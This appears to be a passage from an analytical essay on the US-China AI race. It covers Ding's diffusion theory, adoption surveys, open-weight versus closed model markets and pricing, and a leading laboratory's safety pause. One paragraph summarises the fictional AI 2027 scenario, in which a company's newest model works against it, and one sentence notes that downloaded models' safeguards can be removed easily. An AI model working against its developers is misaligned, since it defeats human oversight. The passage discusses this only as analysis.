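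The two theories differ on the rise of the United States before the First World War. The United States became the world's most productive large economy, even though Germany led in chemistry, the most scientific industry of the time, and German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. If leading industries decided national power, Germany should have been the one to overtake Britain.

Ding attributes the American advantage to machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal to shape. American manufacturers used them to make parts so uniform that any part would fit any product of the same design. The method spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and American colleges trained the mechanical engineers who set it up. Even in chemistry, the United States gained more than Germany by applying basic processes across many industries. Chang Che reports in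 the New Yorker that Ding found American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

This is good evidence that a country can lead the world economy without making most of the inventions, but weaker evidence that machine tools and engineers were the reason the United States did. It also had a huge internal market and plentiful raw materials, which made mass production profitable.

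Ding also uses Japan as a test. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because computers spread more widely through American businesses. Reviewers question several of the book's arguments in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). One of them, David Kang, thinks Japan was too small to catch up. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%.

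Those two percentages cannot use the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so

0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43

and its economy was less than half the size of the American one on the measure that gives 85%. The 71% probably reflects the high value of the yen at the time. To match the United States in total output, Japan would have needed about twice the American output per person, which was never likely. Kang's objection therefore seems right about Japan's chances of overtaking, though the faster spread of computers may still explain why American productivity grew so quickly in the 1990s.

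Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the more general problem that Ding doesn't specify which schools and institutions will spread a technology well, so a reader may infer that a country had good ones because the technology spread. Ding concedes that these institutions have changed form, from night lectures for mechanics in the First Industrial Revolution to computer science degrees in the Third. He maintains that they still serve the same function of giving many people the engineering knowledge a new technology requires.

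### Why adoption is slower than invention

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains why AI might spread slowly even if models improve quickly. They treat the invention of new methods, the building of useful products and adoption as separate stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides adoption into early use and the adaptation of organisations, and he sees limits on speed at every stage.

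| Stage | What happens | How researchers measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Models gain new abilities | Benchmarks | Developers have used up most of what models can learn from the internet |
| Application | Companies build products around the models | Studies of how much the products help | Products have to learn from real use, which took decades for self-driving cars |
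| Early adoption | People and firms start using the products | Surveys | People change their habits at human speed |
| Adaptation | Firms, laws and professions reorganise | Economic statistics | Reorganising takes investment, negotiation and trial and error |

Narayanan's example of adaptation is the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. They gained more after they gave each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and retrained their staff. In a South China Morning Post interview, reposted in part as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first electric dynamo. A four-month lead is less than 1% of that time.

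The slides also give figures that show how much use matters compared with quality. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan puts the resulting increase in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made each hour of use 25% more productive:

total gain = share of hours with AI × gain per hour

Starting from the top of his range, one can compare a better model with wider use.

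| Case | Share of hours | Gain per hour | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.5% | 25% | 0.88% |
| Better model, same use | 3.5% | 30% | 1.05% |
| Same model, twice the use | 7% | 25% | 1.75% |

The better model in the second row is hypothetical. To match a doubling of use, it would have to double the gain per hour, which is a lot to expect from a few months' progress on ordinary office work. Narayanan's figures are old by the standards of AI, and people have surely increased their use since, but the comparison holds at any starting share as long as people still do plenty of work without AI.

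But part of any increase in use comes from better models, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can do jobs that nobody would have trusted to its predecessor.

### What American firms report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share saying yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, about half a percentage point a month, another two firms in every hundred would start using AI during a four-month lead, and half of American firms would be using it by early 2031. However, adoption of a new technology often speeds up for a while before it slows.

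Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which implies that early adoption will run well ahead of adaptation. But it is also consistent with many of the agents not being much use, and a survey of managers cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

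Software development is the best place to look for faster results, because programmers took up AI early and the models are good at their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. So something other than writing code limits how much software people release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, overall output rises by 30% when coding is about 36% of the work:

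1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

The other 64% would include deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree. A model four months newer might write the code even faster, but it would help little with this other work unless it could also do the testing. The missing downloads are a worse sign for AI's economic value, since extra releases that nobody downloads add no value.

### Does China use AI more widely?

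China has a national programme to promote AI adoption, called "AI Plus". The government funds AI in core industries, supports open-source platforms and pushes companies to build AI into their operations. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the underlying theory that models tailored to particular commercial needs will bring benefits sooner than frontier models. If so, China could become much more productive even if its best models and chips stayed behind.

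The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, puts AI's "penetration rate" in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Xinhua, a state news agency, doesn't define the rate. It could mean that 80% of firms in those industries use some AI, or that most of the industries contain at least some use of it. A second official figure is much lower. *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quotes the industry ministry as saying that over 30% of manufacturers "above the designated size" have adopted AI. That category normally means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million.

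The 30% figure is more informative because it describes a known group of companies. But it isn't comparable with the American 22%, because that figure also includes small firms, which are usually slower to adopt new technology.

International surveys have produced contradictory results, as CSIS found when it put three of them side by side. The table adds the official figures.

| Source | Date | What it counts | United States | China |
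|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes | July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey | March 2025 | Respondents using AI for work | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | People of working age using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| US Census Bureau | July 2026 | Businesses using AI | About 22% | No figure |
| NDRC | Late 2026 | "Penetration" of key industries | No figure | Over 80% |
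| Chinese industry ministry | December 2026 | Larger manufacturers using AI | No figure | Over 30% |

China leads in the first survey, the two countries tie in the second, and the United States leads in the third. Microsoft's percentages would mean about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones, so which country leads in the same survey can depend on whether we compare total users or the share of people using AI. Total users may matter for collecting data and building a market, but the effect on productivity depends on the share.

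The Wire China reports that China's most popular models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, even though over 90% of the country's population is online. It adds that the use of open models is hard to measure because anyone can download and adapt them. Alibaba's user count, for example, would not include a factory that runs its own copy of Qwen.

China had about 2 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States, and installed 54% of that year's new robots worldwide, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Many of these machines repeat fixed movements and contain little or no AI. But a factory that already has robots, sensors and the engineers to maintain them has less to change when better AI for controlling machines becomes available. The United States has a similar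 advantage in office work, because its companies have moved far more of their data and software to the cloud.

People often cite Ding in support of the Chinese approach, but he concluded in the book that the United States was better placed to spread AI because its universities train AI engineers more widely and its firms use more software. By early 2026 he was less comfortable with that conclusion. He acknowledged that the Trump administration had named slow adoption as a bottleneck, but said in the *China vs. USA* interview that its other policies had harmed diffusion much more than the administration had helped it.

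Chinese experts suggest that most of the work of adopting AI is still to come. Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy told Xinhua that many earlier applications never got beyond sample projects. He expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, and warns schools and hospitals against rushing. The government has set up more than 30 pilot bases where companies can test applications before paying for them. The firm Inspur Yunzhou is building one in Jinan that will test industrial software in 20 demonstration projects. Global Times lists high deployment costs and fragmented uses among the remaining obstacles.

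The programme's targets mostly count installations. A plan from October 2026 calls for AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies and 100 flagship agent applications by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). A company can count towards such a target even if its staff barely use the software. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, asks what counts as successful uptake and by whose metrics, and warns that technical systems are prone to overstatement. His question is especially relevant to a rate of 80% that nobody has defined, since officials are under pressure to report progress.

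### What public weights add

Public weights help AI spread widely because they remove several reasons for a business not to use it. A hospital or chip factory can run the model on its own computers and keep its data there. Engineers can retrain it on the company's documents or shrink it to fit inside a machine. Competition between hosting companies also keeps the price low. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US Congress, argues that cheap open models help China deploy AI across factories, logistics networks and robotics. These deployments yield real-world data that can improve the next generation of systems.

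If that feedback is strong, adoption could also compound, because models with more users would improve faster. This is plausible for robots, which have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. It is less clear for chatbots, and a company that downloads a model and runs it privately sends no data back to the developer.

But publishing weights is an odd way to gain an advantage over another country, which can download them too. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and CSIS points out that some of America's success with AI may therefore depend on Chinese models. As more good models become public, countries differ less in their access to them, and Ding's theory should apply more.

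China may still benefit from other countries' dependence. A developing country whose banks and ministries build on Alibaba's Qwen will probably train its engineers on Chinese tools and buy Chinese services later. The dependence is milder than with a closed model, because Alibaba cannot withdraw a version that people have already downloaded. But users would still rely on Alibaba for the next version, and they would be exposed to the model's faults. DW cites a warning that security weaknesses and censorship in models such as DeepSeek could put developers and consumers at risk.

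It is uncertain how far countries have come to depend on China's open weights. RAND (2026) compared the use of American and Chinese models in 135 countries by counting visits to the developers' websites from April 2024 to May 2025. Website traffic is a reasonable measure of chatbot use, but it misses companies that run downloaded models, which is the main way this dependence could develop.

### The July 2026 letter

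American companies made the case for adoption in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, while people in Washington were discussing a ban on Chinese open models. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now supports most of the internet and many American military systems. The signatories present that software as a shared foundation on which generations of engineers could build. According to Fortune (2026), they urged policymakers to promote open-weight models to keep American leadership.

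According to Noqta (2026), the 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Fortune reported on 28 July that Microsoft had later posted a longer list that included OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon.

When he shared the letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that open models strengthen safety and cyber security, speed up innovation and diffusion, and "enable sovereignty". The signatories also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, so being closed does not by itself make them safe. Michele Catasta of Replit, which makes coding tools and signed the letter, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful precedent.

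Most of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent those chips out. Replit benefits when many developers compete to supply it with models. Anthropic did not sign, which also fits its interests because it sells only closed models, though it has raised safety concerns about open weights too.

The argument about diffusion is still good. A ban on Chinese weights would take cheap models away from American firms, while everyone else could keep their copies and download more. A ban would make more sense if the models endangered the American companies using them, for example through hidden faults. The diffusion argument doesn't settle whether developers should publish models with dangerous cyber skills.

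### Will AI spread faster than electricity?

Ding's historical cases played out over decades, which makes them hard to apply to AI. Daniel Drezner, one of his reviewers, observes that with such long delays, a change in the balance of power begins decades before anyone can see it, and no politician plans that far ahead. He adds that nobody can know in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. That uncertainty seems small for AI, since so many occupations already use it.

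There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. It is software, so a company with computers and an internet connection can start using it in an afternoon. Microsoft claims that AI has spread faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. Unlike a generator, AI can also help with its own installation, since an agent can connect a firm's databases, write the missing documentation and teach the staff. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique in that its self-replication might become the main force spreading it.

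Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that starting to use AI is the fast part. The gap between 40% of adults and at most 3.5% of working hours supports them, and so does McKinsey's flat 37%. An agent that connects databases in an hour cannot decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake, or persuade a union to accept new job descriptions. New companies could avoid some of this by organising around AI from the start, but would still need years to take customers from established firms.

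If AI spread ten times as fast as electricity did, its main gains would arrive after four years. A four-month lead would then be about 8% of the wait, compared with less than 1% at electricity's pace. That is still a modest advantage, and a country that reorganised its businesses a year sooner than its rivals would gain more.

Very fast diffusion would weaken Ding's theory in another way. If AI could do nearly all the work of installing itself, a country would no longer need many engineers to benefit from it. Computing power and permission to use AI would matter more, so a country with few chips might be unable to use AI widely no matter how well it had trained its people.

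### If the leader keeps pulling away

Adoption can make up for a worse model only up to a point. Assume that the benefit a country gets from AI is proportional to the quality of its models multiplied by the share of work in which it uses them. To match the leader, a follower then needs

follower's share = leader's share × leader's quality / follower's quality

Suppose the leader uses AI in 20% of its work and is four months ahead. The ratios in the table come from the earlier example of two laboratories, in which automated research made the leader's progress either steady or strongly accelerating.

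| Progress | Leader's quality divided by follower's | Share the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.26 | 25% |
| Strong acceleration, month 20 | 2 | 40% |
| Strong acceleration, month 23 | 5 | 100% |

If AI progress is steady, the follower can keep up with the leader by using AI only slightly more widely, which a good training programme might achieve. If progress accelerates strongly, the follower would soon have to use AI for everything to keep up, and a little later even that would not be enough. Ding's advice is therefore sound only if leads don't compound for long.

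In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves. They reject the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to a model's quality. Many of the limits on what a system can do are outside the system. If a model designs a drug in an hour, the drug still has to go through a clinical trial, so a model five times as good might not get it to patients much sooner.

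This reply is convincing for medicine, construction and most other parts of the economy, but much less so for tasks that need few users and little permission. A laboratory can use a model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and an intelligence agency can use one to break into a rival's networks. Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside the case that worries their opponents most, "superintelligent" AI. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they consider that notion incoherent as people usually describe it, and their account of how people would stay in control doesn't cover it. Their argument is therefore less reassuring to someone who thinks such systems are possible.

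CSIS also compares the economic risks of the two strategies. American growth now depends heavily on investment in AI. Without spending on information-processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, so a loss of confidence in frontier AI could cause a wider downturn. China spreads subsidies across whole industries, which creates fierce competition but leaves companies with little profit. Under similar policies, total profits in its electric vehicle industry fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. If the same happens to Chinese AI companies, they may struggle to pay for the next generation of free models.

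## For which uses does the best model beat a good-enough one?

The best model is worth its price when the result depends on outdoing a rival, when weaker models can't do the job, or when the job is long and its mistakes are expensive to find. For most routine work, a model four months older does about as well for much less money. Customers seem to choose roughly this way. On two large marketplaces for AI models, open-weight models handled most of the text by September 2026, but customers spent about three quarters of their money on closed models.

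### Thresholds and contests

Sorting invoices is a threshold task, meaning that once a model does it well enough, doing it better adds little. Suppose a company handles 10,000 invoices a month. A model from four months ago misfiles 20 of them, the newest model misfiles 15, and each mistake takes $5 of a clerk's time to correct. The newest model saves $25 a month, so the company should pay at most a quarter of a cent more per invoice for it.

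A contest is a task in which the result depends on doing better than an opponent. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads the open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional office work. The Elo scale comes from chess and converts a lead into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A 92-point lead corresponds to a 63% win rate. If two otherwise equal consultancies used these models to write competing bids, the one with Fable would win about 63 of every 100 contracts. Kimi's bids might be competent, but a losing bid earns nothing. If both consultancies bought Fable, each would win about 50, and both would be paying more than for Kimi. Yet neither could switch back alone without expecting to lose contracts. The seller of the best model can therefore charge a lot for its use in contests, even if its customers as a group gain nothing.

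A task that once needed only a good-enough model can become a contest. For example, invoice sorting becomes one when fraudsters start designing fake invoices to fool the model, much as attackers in cyber security adapt to whatever defenders use.

For some tasks, only the strongest model succeeds. Its owner has a monopoly on those tasks for about four months, and the value of that monopoly depends on what the owner can keep afterwards. A company can patent a drug it discovers with its model, and the first mathematician to prove a theorem keeps the credit. But if one company can automate its tax returns in March and everybody else can by July, its only advantage is four months of saved accountants' fees.

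### Long tasks magnify small differences

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. Then

chance of success = p^n

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. A model with a 99.5% chance per step completes it 61% of the time. The same half-point difference hardly matters on a ten-step task, where the success rates are 90% and 95%. On a 500-step task both models usually fail, but the better one succeeds 8% of the time and the other less than 1%.

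The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody fixes a mistake. Real agents run their code, read the error messages and try again. If both models caught and fixed nine mistakes out of ten, their success rates on 100 steps would rise to 90% and 95%, and most of the gap would disappear. But a stronger model is probably also better at noticing its own mistakes, which would widen the gap again. Mistakes also cluster, because a model that misunderstands its instructions at the start may get every later step wrong.

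The same reasoning can be applied to the actual lag. On Mozilla's estimate of the lag, open-weight models have a time horizon of about seven hours when closed models have one of 12. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work, their chances of success are:

| Length of task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 90% |
| 7 hours | 67% | 49% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 30% |
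| 24 hours | 25% | 9% |

On a seven-hour task the closed model is already well ahead of the open one, and on a 24-hour task it succeeds nearly three times as often. Mozilla therefore oversimplifies when it concludes that either model is good enough for tasks under eight hours and that neither is for tasks over twelve.

### When it is cheaper to try again

A customer can also make up for a weaker model by running it repeatedly. In OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026), Peter Walker of the marketplace OpenRouter gives the example of a $1 request that succeeds 80% of the time and so costs $1.25 per successful answer. Somebody also has to find out which answers were successful, so a fuller version is

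cost per success = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose an attempt at the earlier 100-step task costs $1 with the weaker model and $6 with the better one. If a computer can check the result for almost nothing, a success costs $2.73 on average with the weaker model and $9.90 with the better one. If an engineer spends $50 worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs $139 with the weaker model and $92 with the better one. The better model is cheaper once checking costs more than about $6.60 per attempt.

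A good-enough model can be the better choice even for long tasks if success is easy to recognise, as when a program passes its tests, because the model can retry until it succeeds. Retrying doesn't help if the model lacks an ability the task requires, or if a mistake does harm before anybody can check it, for example if the agent has already paid the wrong supplier.

### Why cheap models stayed unpopular in 2025

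Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combined benchmark scores with daily data on each model's use and price on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science questions. Yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and accounted for 96% of the revenue.

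The low price of open models comes largely from competition between hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. When Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and scores, the open ones were used 63% to 88% less, although some versions of the estimate were too imprecise to rule out chance.

They then simulated a market in which customers dropped every closed model that had a cheaper, higher-scoring open alternative at the time. The open Qwen 235B, for example, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at less than a tenth of the price. Average prices in the simulation fell by about 70%. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion, that would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

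The $24.8 billion estimate is probably too high. It extrapolates from less than 1% of the market and compares models on one benchmark at a time, counting the higher scorer as better. A company that uses a model to maintain old software may not care how well the model answers science questions. Nagle and Yue accept that benchmarks can miss qualities customers want. They list other possible reasons for paying more, including the cost of adapting prompts and workflows to a new model, legal recourse against an established supplier, and ignorance of cheaper options. Some managers wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their company's data to the public. Nagle and Yue can't separate the effects of these reasons.

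It does show that a large part of the closed companies' business did not depend on having the best model. Much of the replaceable use was of small or ageing closed models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### What changed in 2026

Open-weight models have since taken over much of the volume. Vercel, which runs a service similar to OpenRouter's, publishes monthly figures.

| Marketplace and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
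|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, late September 2026 | 60% | 26% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | Not reported |
| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | 23% |

The July figures are from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figure is from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The September figures are from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. Vercel values tokens at list prices, so its spending shares ignore discounts.

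Closed models' sales did not fall even though they lost share. According to OnlyCFO, OpenRouter's customers used 164 trillion tokens a week in late September 2026 at an average of $0.14 per million, or about $23 million a week. Roughly $17 million of that went to closed models. Nagle and Yue put closed models' revenue at $4.2 million for one week of September 2025, so it appears to have quadrupled in a year, though the two sources calculate spending differently.

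Spending is concentrated in difficult work. In July, Anthropic received 65% of all spending through Vercel while handling 30% of the tokens. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the money. Vercel concludes that customers first decide how capable a model the task needs, then look for the cheapest model at that level. We would expect this behavior if some tasks need only a certain level of capability and others benefit from every improvement.

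More detailed breakdowns deserve less trust. Vercel (2026) reported that back-office agents accounted for 15% of tokens but only 6% of spending in April. For July, it reported that the same work was the most expensive per token, with a share of spending two and a half times its share of tokens. Either companies moved this work to much better models within three months or one of the figures is wrong.

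American export controls took Claude Fable 5 off Vercel for three weeks in June, providing a rare chance to see what customers do without the best model. When it returned on 1 July, its daily volume quickly recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. Many of the earlier users had presumably found something else good enough. The new users still thought Fable was worth paying for, and it soon accounted for 13% of all spending.

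### How far to trust these samples

OpenRouter and Vercel attract customers who like to compare models and can switch easily. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. At $23 million a week, its customers would spend about $1.2 billion a year. That is less than 2% of the annualised revenue of over $65 billion that Cloutier and colleagues attributed to Anthropic alone in August.

Large companies seem to behave differently. YipitData (2026), which sells market data, found that customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services still strongly preferred premium frontier models, and that the prices they paid had changed little since the start of the year. But its comparison covers the first months of 2026, before the summer's strongest open-weight models came out.

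Tokens are also a poor measure of work. Most of OpenRouter's traffic now comes from software agents, which resend the same long text at every step. In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens, while Claude Opus 5.5, in eighth place, processed five trillion, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Opus would still have brought in more revenue if its tokens cost over eight times as much as Flash's. That is quite possible, since in July even Anthropic's cheapest model cost more than ten times as much per token on Vercel as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, though DeepSeek has raised some of its prices since.

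Both marketplaces also miss companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Are closed models better than their scores?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models have been more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well. He expects closed models to dominate work where a person keeps bringing new problems, such as programming or analysis, and open models to gain in repetitive automation. Closed laboratories may also improve faster at assisting people, because they can train on what happens when customers use their coding agents.

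Earlier in 2026, Lambert argued in Interconnects that people who depend on coding agents will always pay for the best one, and said he would pay $2,000 a month himself. He expected businesses automating a narrow job to find an open model that does it well enough and keep it, because setting up a replacement is expensive. Vercel's data fit the first prediction better than the second. In July, three quarters of its larger customers moved at least a tenth of their tokens to different models, and 81% of all tokens ran on models added to the service within the previous six months. But many of those customers are software companies that can switch models by changing a line of code, which a bank or an insurer usually can't do.

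Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, are more impressed by recent open models. They say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Prices support their view. Vercel found that Kimi K3 and the older GLM-5.2 won substantial business at more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token. Customers would probably not pay that much for work the cheapest model could do. In finance, Tencent's Hy4 came first in a blind test judged by 213 professionals, according to PYMNTS. A blind test removes the effect of brand, but it can't show how a model performs over months of unfamiliar work.

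These views are compatible, because an open model can be good enough for many paid tasks and still be less dependable than its scores suggest. If Lambert is right, the measured lag is about right for a company that can test a model thoroughly on one job, but it understates the practical lag for people whose work keeps changing.

### Is the model becoming a commodity?

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that training a large model no longer gives a company a lasting advantage. By his account, training costs rose from about $43,000 for GPT-2 to about $500 million for GPT-4.5, while each generation brought a smaller improvement. Then DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported cost of under $6 million, using published techniques. Grogan adds that investors hid the problem. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, which spent much of its capital on Amazon's chips and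 cloud services, so high training costs brought Amazon revenue and could be used to argue for a higher valuation. He expects the profits to go to companies that build applications on interchangeable models.

The comparison of costs is misleading because DeepSeek's figure covers final training but not earlier research and experiments. As a follower, DeepSeek also had less to discover. Grogan's prediction that open models would take over ordinary work is better supported, since they have done so on both marketplaces since he published his preprint in March.

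But customers don't yet treat models as interchangeable. If they did, Anthropic could not have charged 4.4 times the average price of other companies' tokens in July, up from 3.4 times in June. Cheaper models haven't reduced total spending. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The strongest recent evidence for Grogan's view is that open models' share of spending on Vercel rose from under 9% to 23% between July and September.

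Each fixed level of ability seems to become a commodity within months, as hosts compete to sell open models that have reached it. The leading laboratory can keep charging a premium if it releases a better model before that happens. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in nearly $22 billion in four months. Grogan cites a 2024 projection by Amodei that a frontier training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic also has to pay to run its models and much of its revenue comes from older ones. It suggests that a short lead can pay for the next model as long as customers keep wanting the best, and that the business would be in trouble if most of them decided last year's model was good enough.

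### Why sales are a poor guide to strategic value

Customers buy closed models for many reasons other than intelligence. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models, only 17% said the models weren't good enough. More named the cost of computing infrastructure (27%), security and compliance (26%), or maintenance (24%). Closed companies sell their models with hosting, support and the certifications that hospitals and large firms require. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) adds that closed companies may offer contractual assurances that suppliers of open models cannot. A company could keep most of this business for years without the best model, so high revenue is weak evidence that its lead in capability is worth much.

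Open models can be valuable even when they bring in little revenue. If a factory replaces $6,000 of closed tokens with $1,000 of open ones and gets the same work done, recorded spending falls by $5,000, but the factory is better off. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. At the average price of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, about six cents per million, those tokens would bring in roughly $900 million a year, which is tiny beside Anthropic's revenue despite the enormous amount of use. The previous section's case for wide adoption rests on gains like the factory's, most of which go to the user.

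Sales figures may barely reflect the contests in which a lead matters most. An intelligence agency might use only a few million tokens to find one flaw in a rival's network, and a trading firm has good reason to hide how it uses its best model. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model for its own research sells nothing.

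## Can a lead of a few months be spent on safety?

A laboratory that is a few months ahead can pause for a few weeks to improve its security and testing without losing its lead. Anthropic says it did this in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that slowing down could give safety researchers an extra year or two, but no laboratory is far enough ahead to wait that long alone. For a delay of that length, rivals would have to slow down too, including those that publish their weights.

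### How a lead pays for a delay

A laboratory that is level with its rivals falls behind if it stops to fix a problem. One that is ahead can stop and still be first when it resumes, as long as the stop is shorter than the lead:

lead afterwards = lead before − delay + rivals' own delays

The leading developer could use the time to protect its weights or look for hidden faults in its newest model. Other people could use the time too. Noahpinion, an economics blog, mentions better security around biology laboratories as one precaution that a slowdown might allow.

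Public weights limit how long a developer can pause for safety work before others catch up. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's staff are five to seven months ahead of people who rely on downloads. If Anthropic stopped improving its best internal model today and followers kept their pace, anyone could download an equally capable model within about that time and easily remove its safeguards. A longer pause might still help Anthropic understand its own models, but it would no longer keep those abilities away from criminals. Followers might slow down, though, because a pause would leave them less to distill and imitate.

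In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, the leading American company uses a lead of about two months over a Chinese rival to make its AI safer. After the company finds signs that its newest model is working against it, a committee of officials and executives votes to slow down. The company goes back to an older model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. It stays ahead because the US government arranges for it to get most of the other American laboratories' chips. The scenario is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its authors thought plausible, but they evidently didn't think a two-month lead would be enough without the extra chips.

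### Anthropic's six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

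*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because leads are so short. The table compares the six-week (42-day) delay with the leads he gives, which are a few months between American companies (taken here as three) and 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

| Lead | Length | Share used up by six weeks | What remains |
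|---|---|---|---|
| Over another American laboratory | 91 days | 46% | 49 days |
| Over the best open-weight model (Raschka's index, 3 December) | 93 days | 45% | 51 days |
| Over Chinese models, low figure | 183 days | 23% | 141 days |
| Over Chinese models, high figure | 365 days | 12% | 323 days |

The delay is large compared with Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google, if it has one, and modest compared with its lead over China.

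The calculation assumes that Anthropic loses all six weeks and that nobody else changes pace. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* describes a footnote to the essay in which Amodei says smaller-scale work will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. The delay would also set Anthropic back less relative to its rivals if they slowed down, and more if they sped up. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has increased, each lost week also means more lost progress than it used to.

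The pause in releases costs Anthropic sales, but it may lengthen the company's lead, because its research continues and rivals can't distill its newest models.

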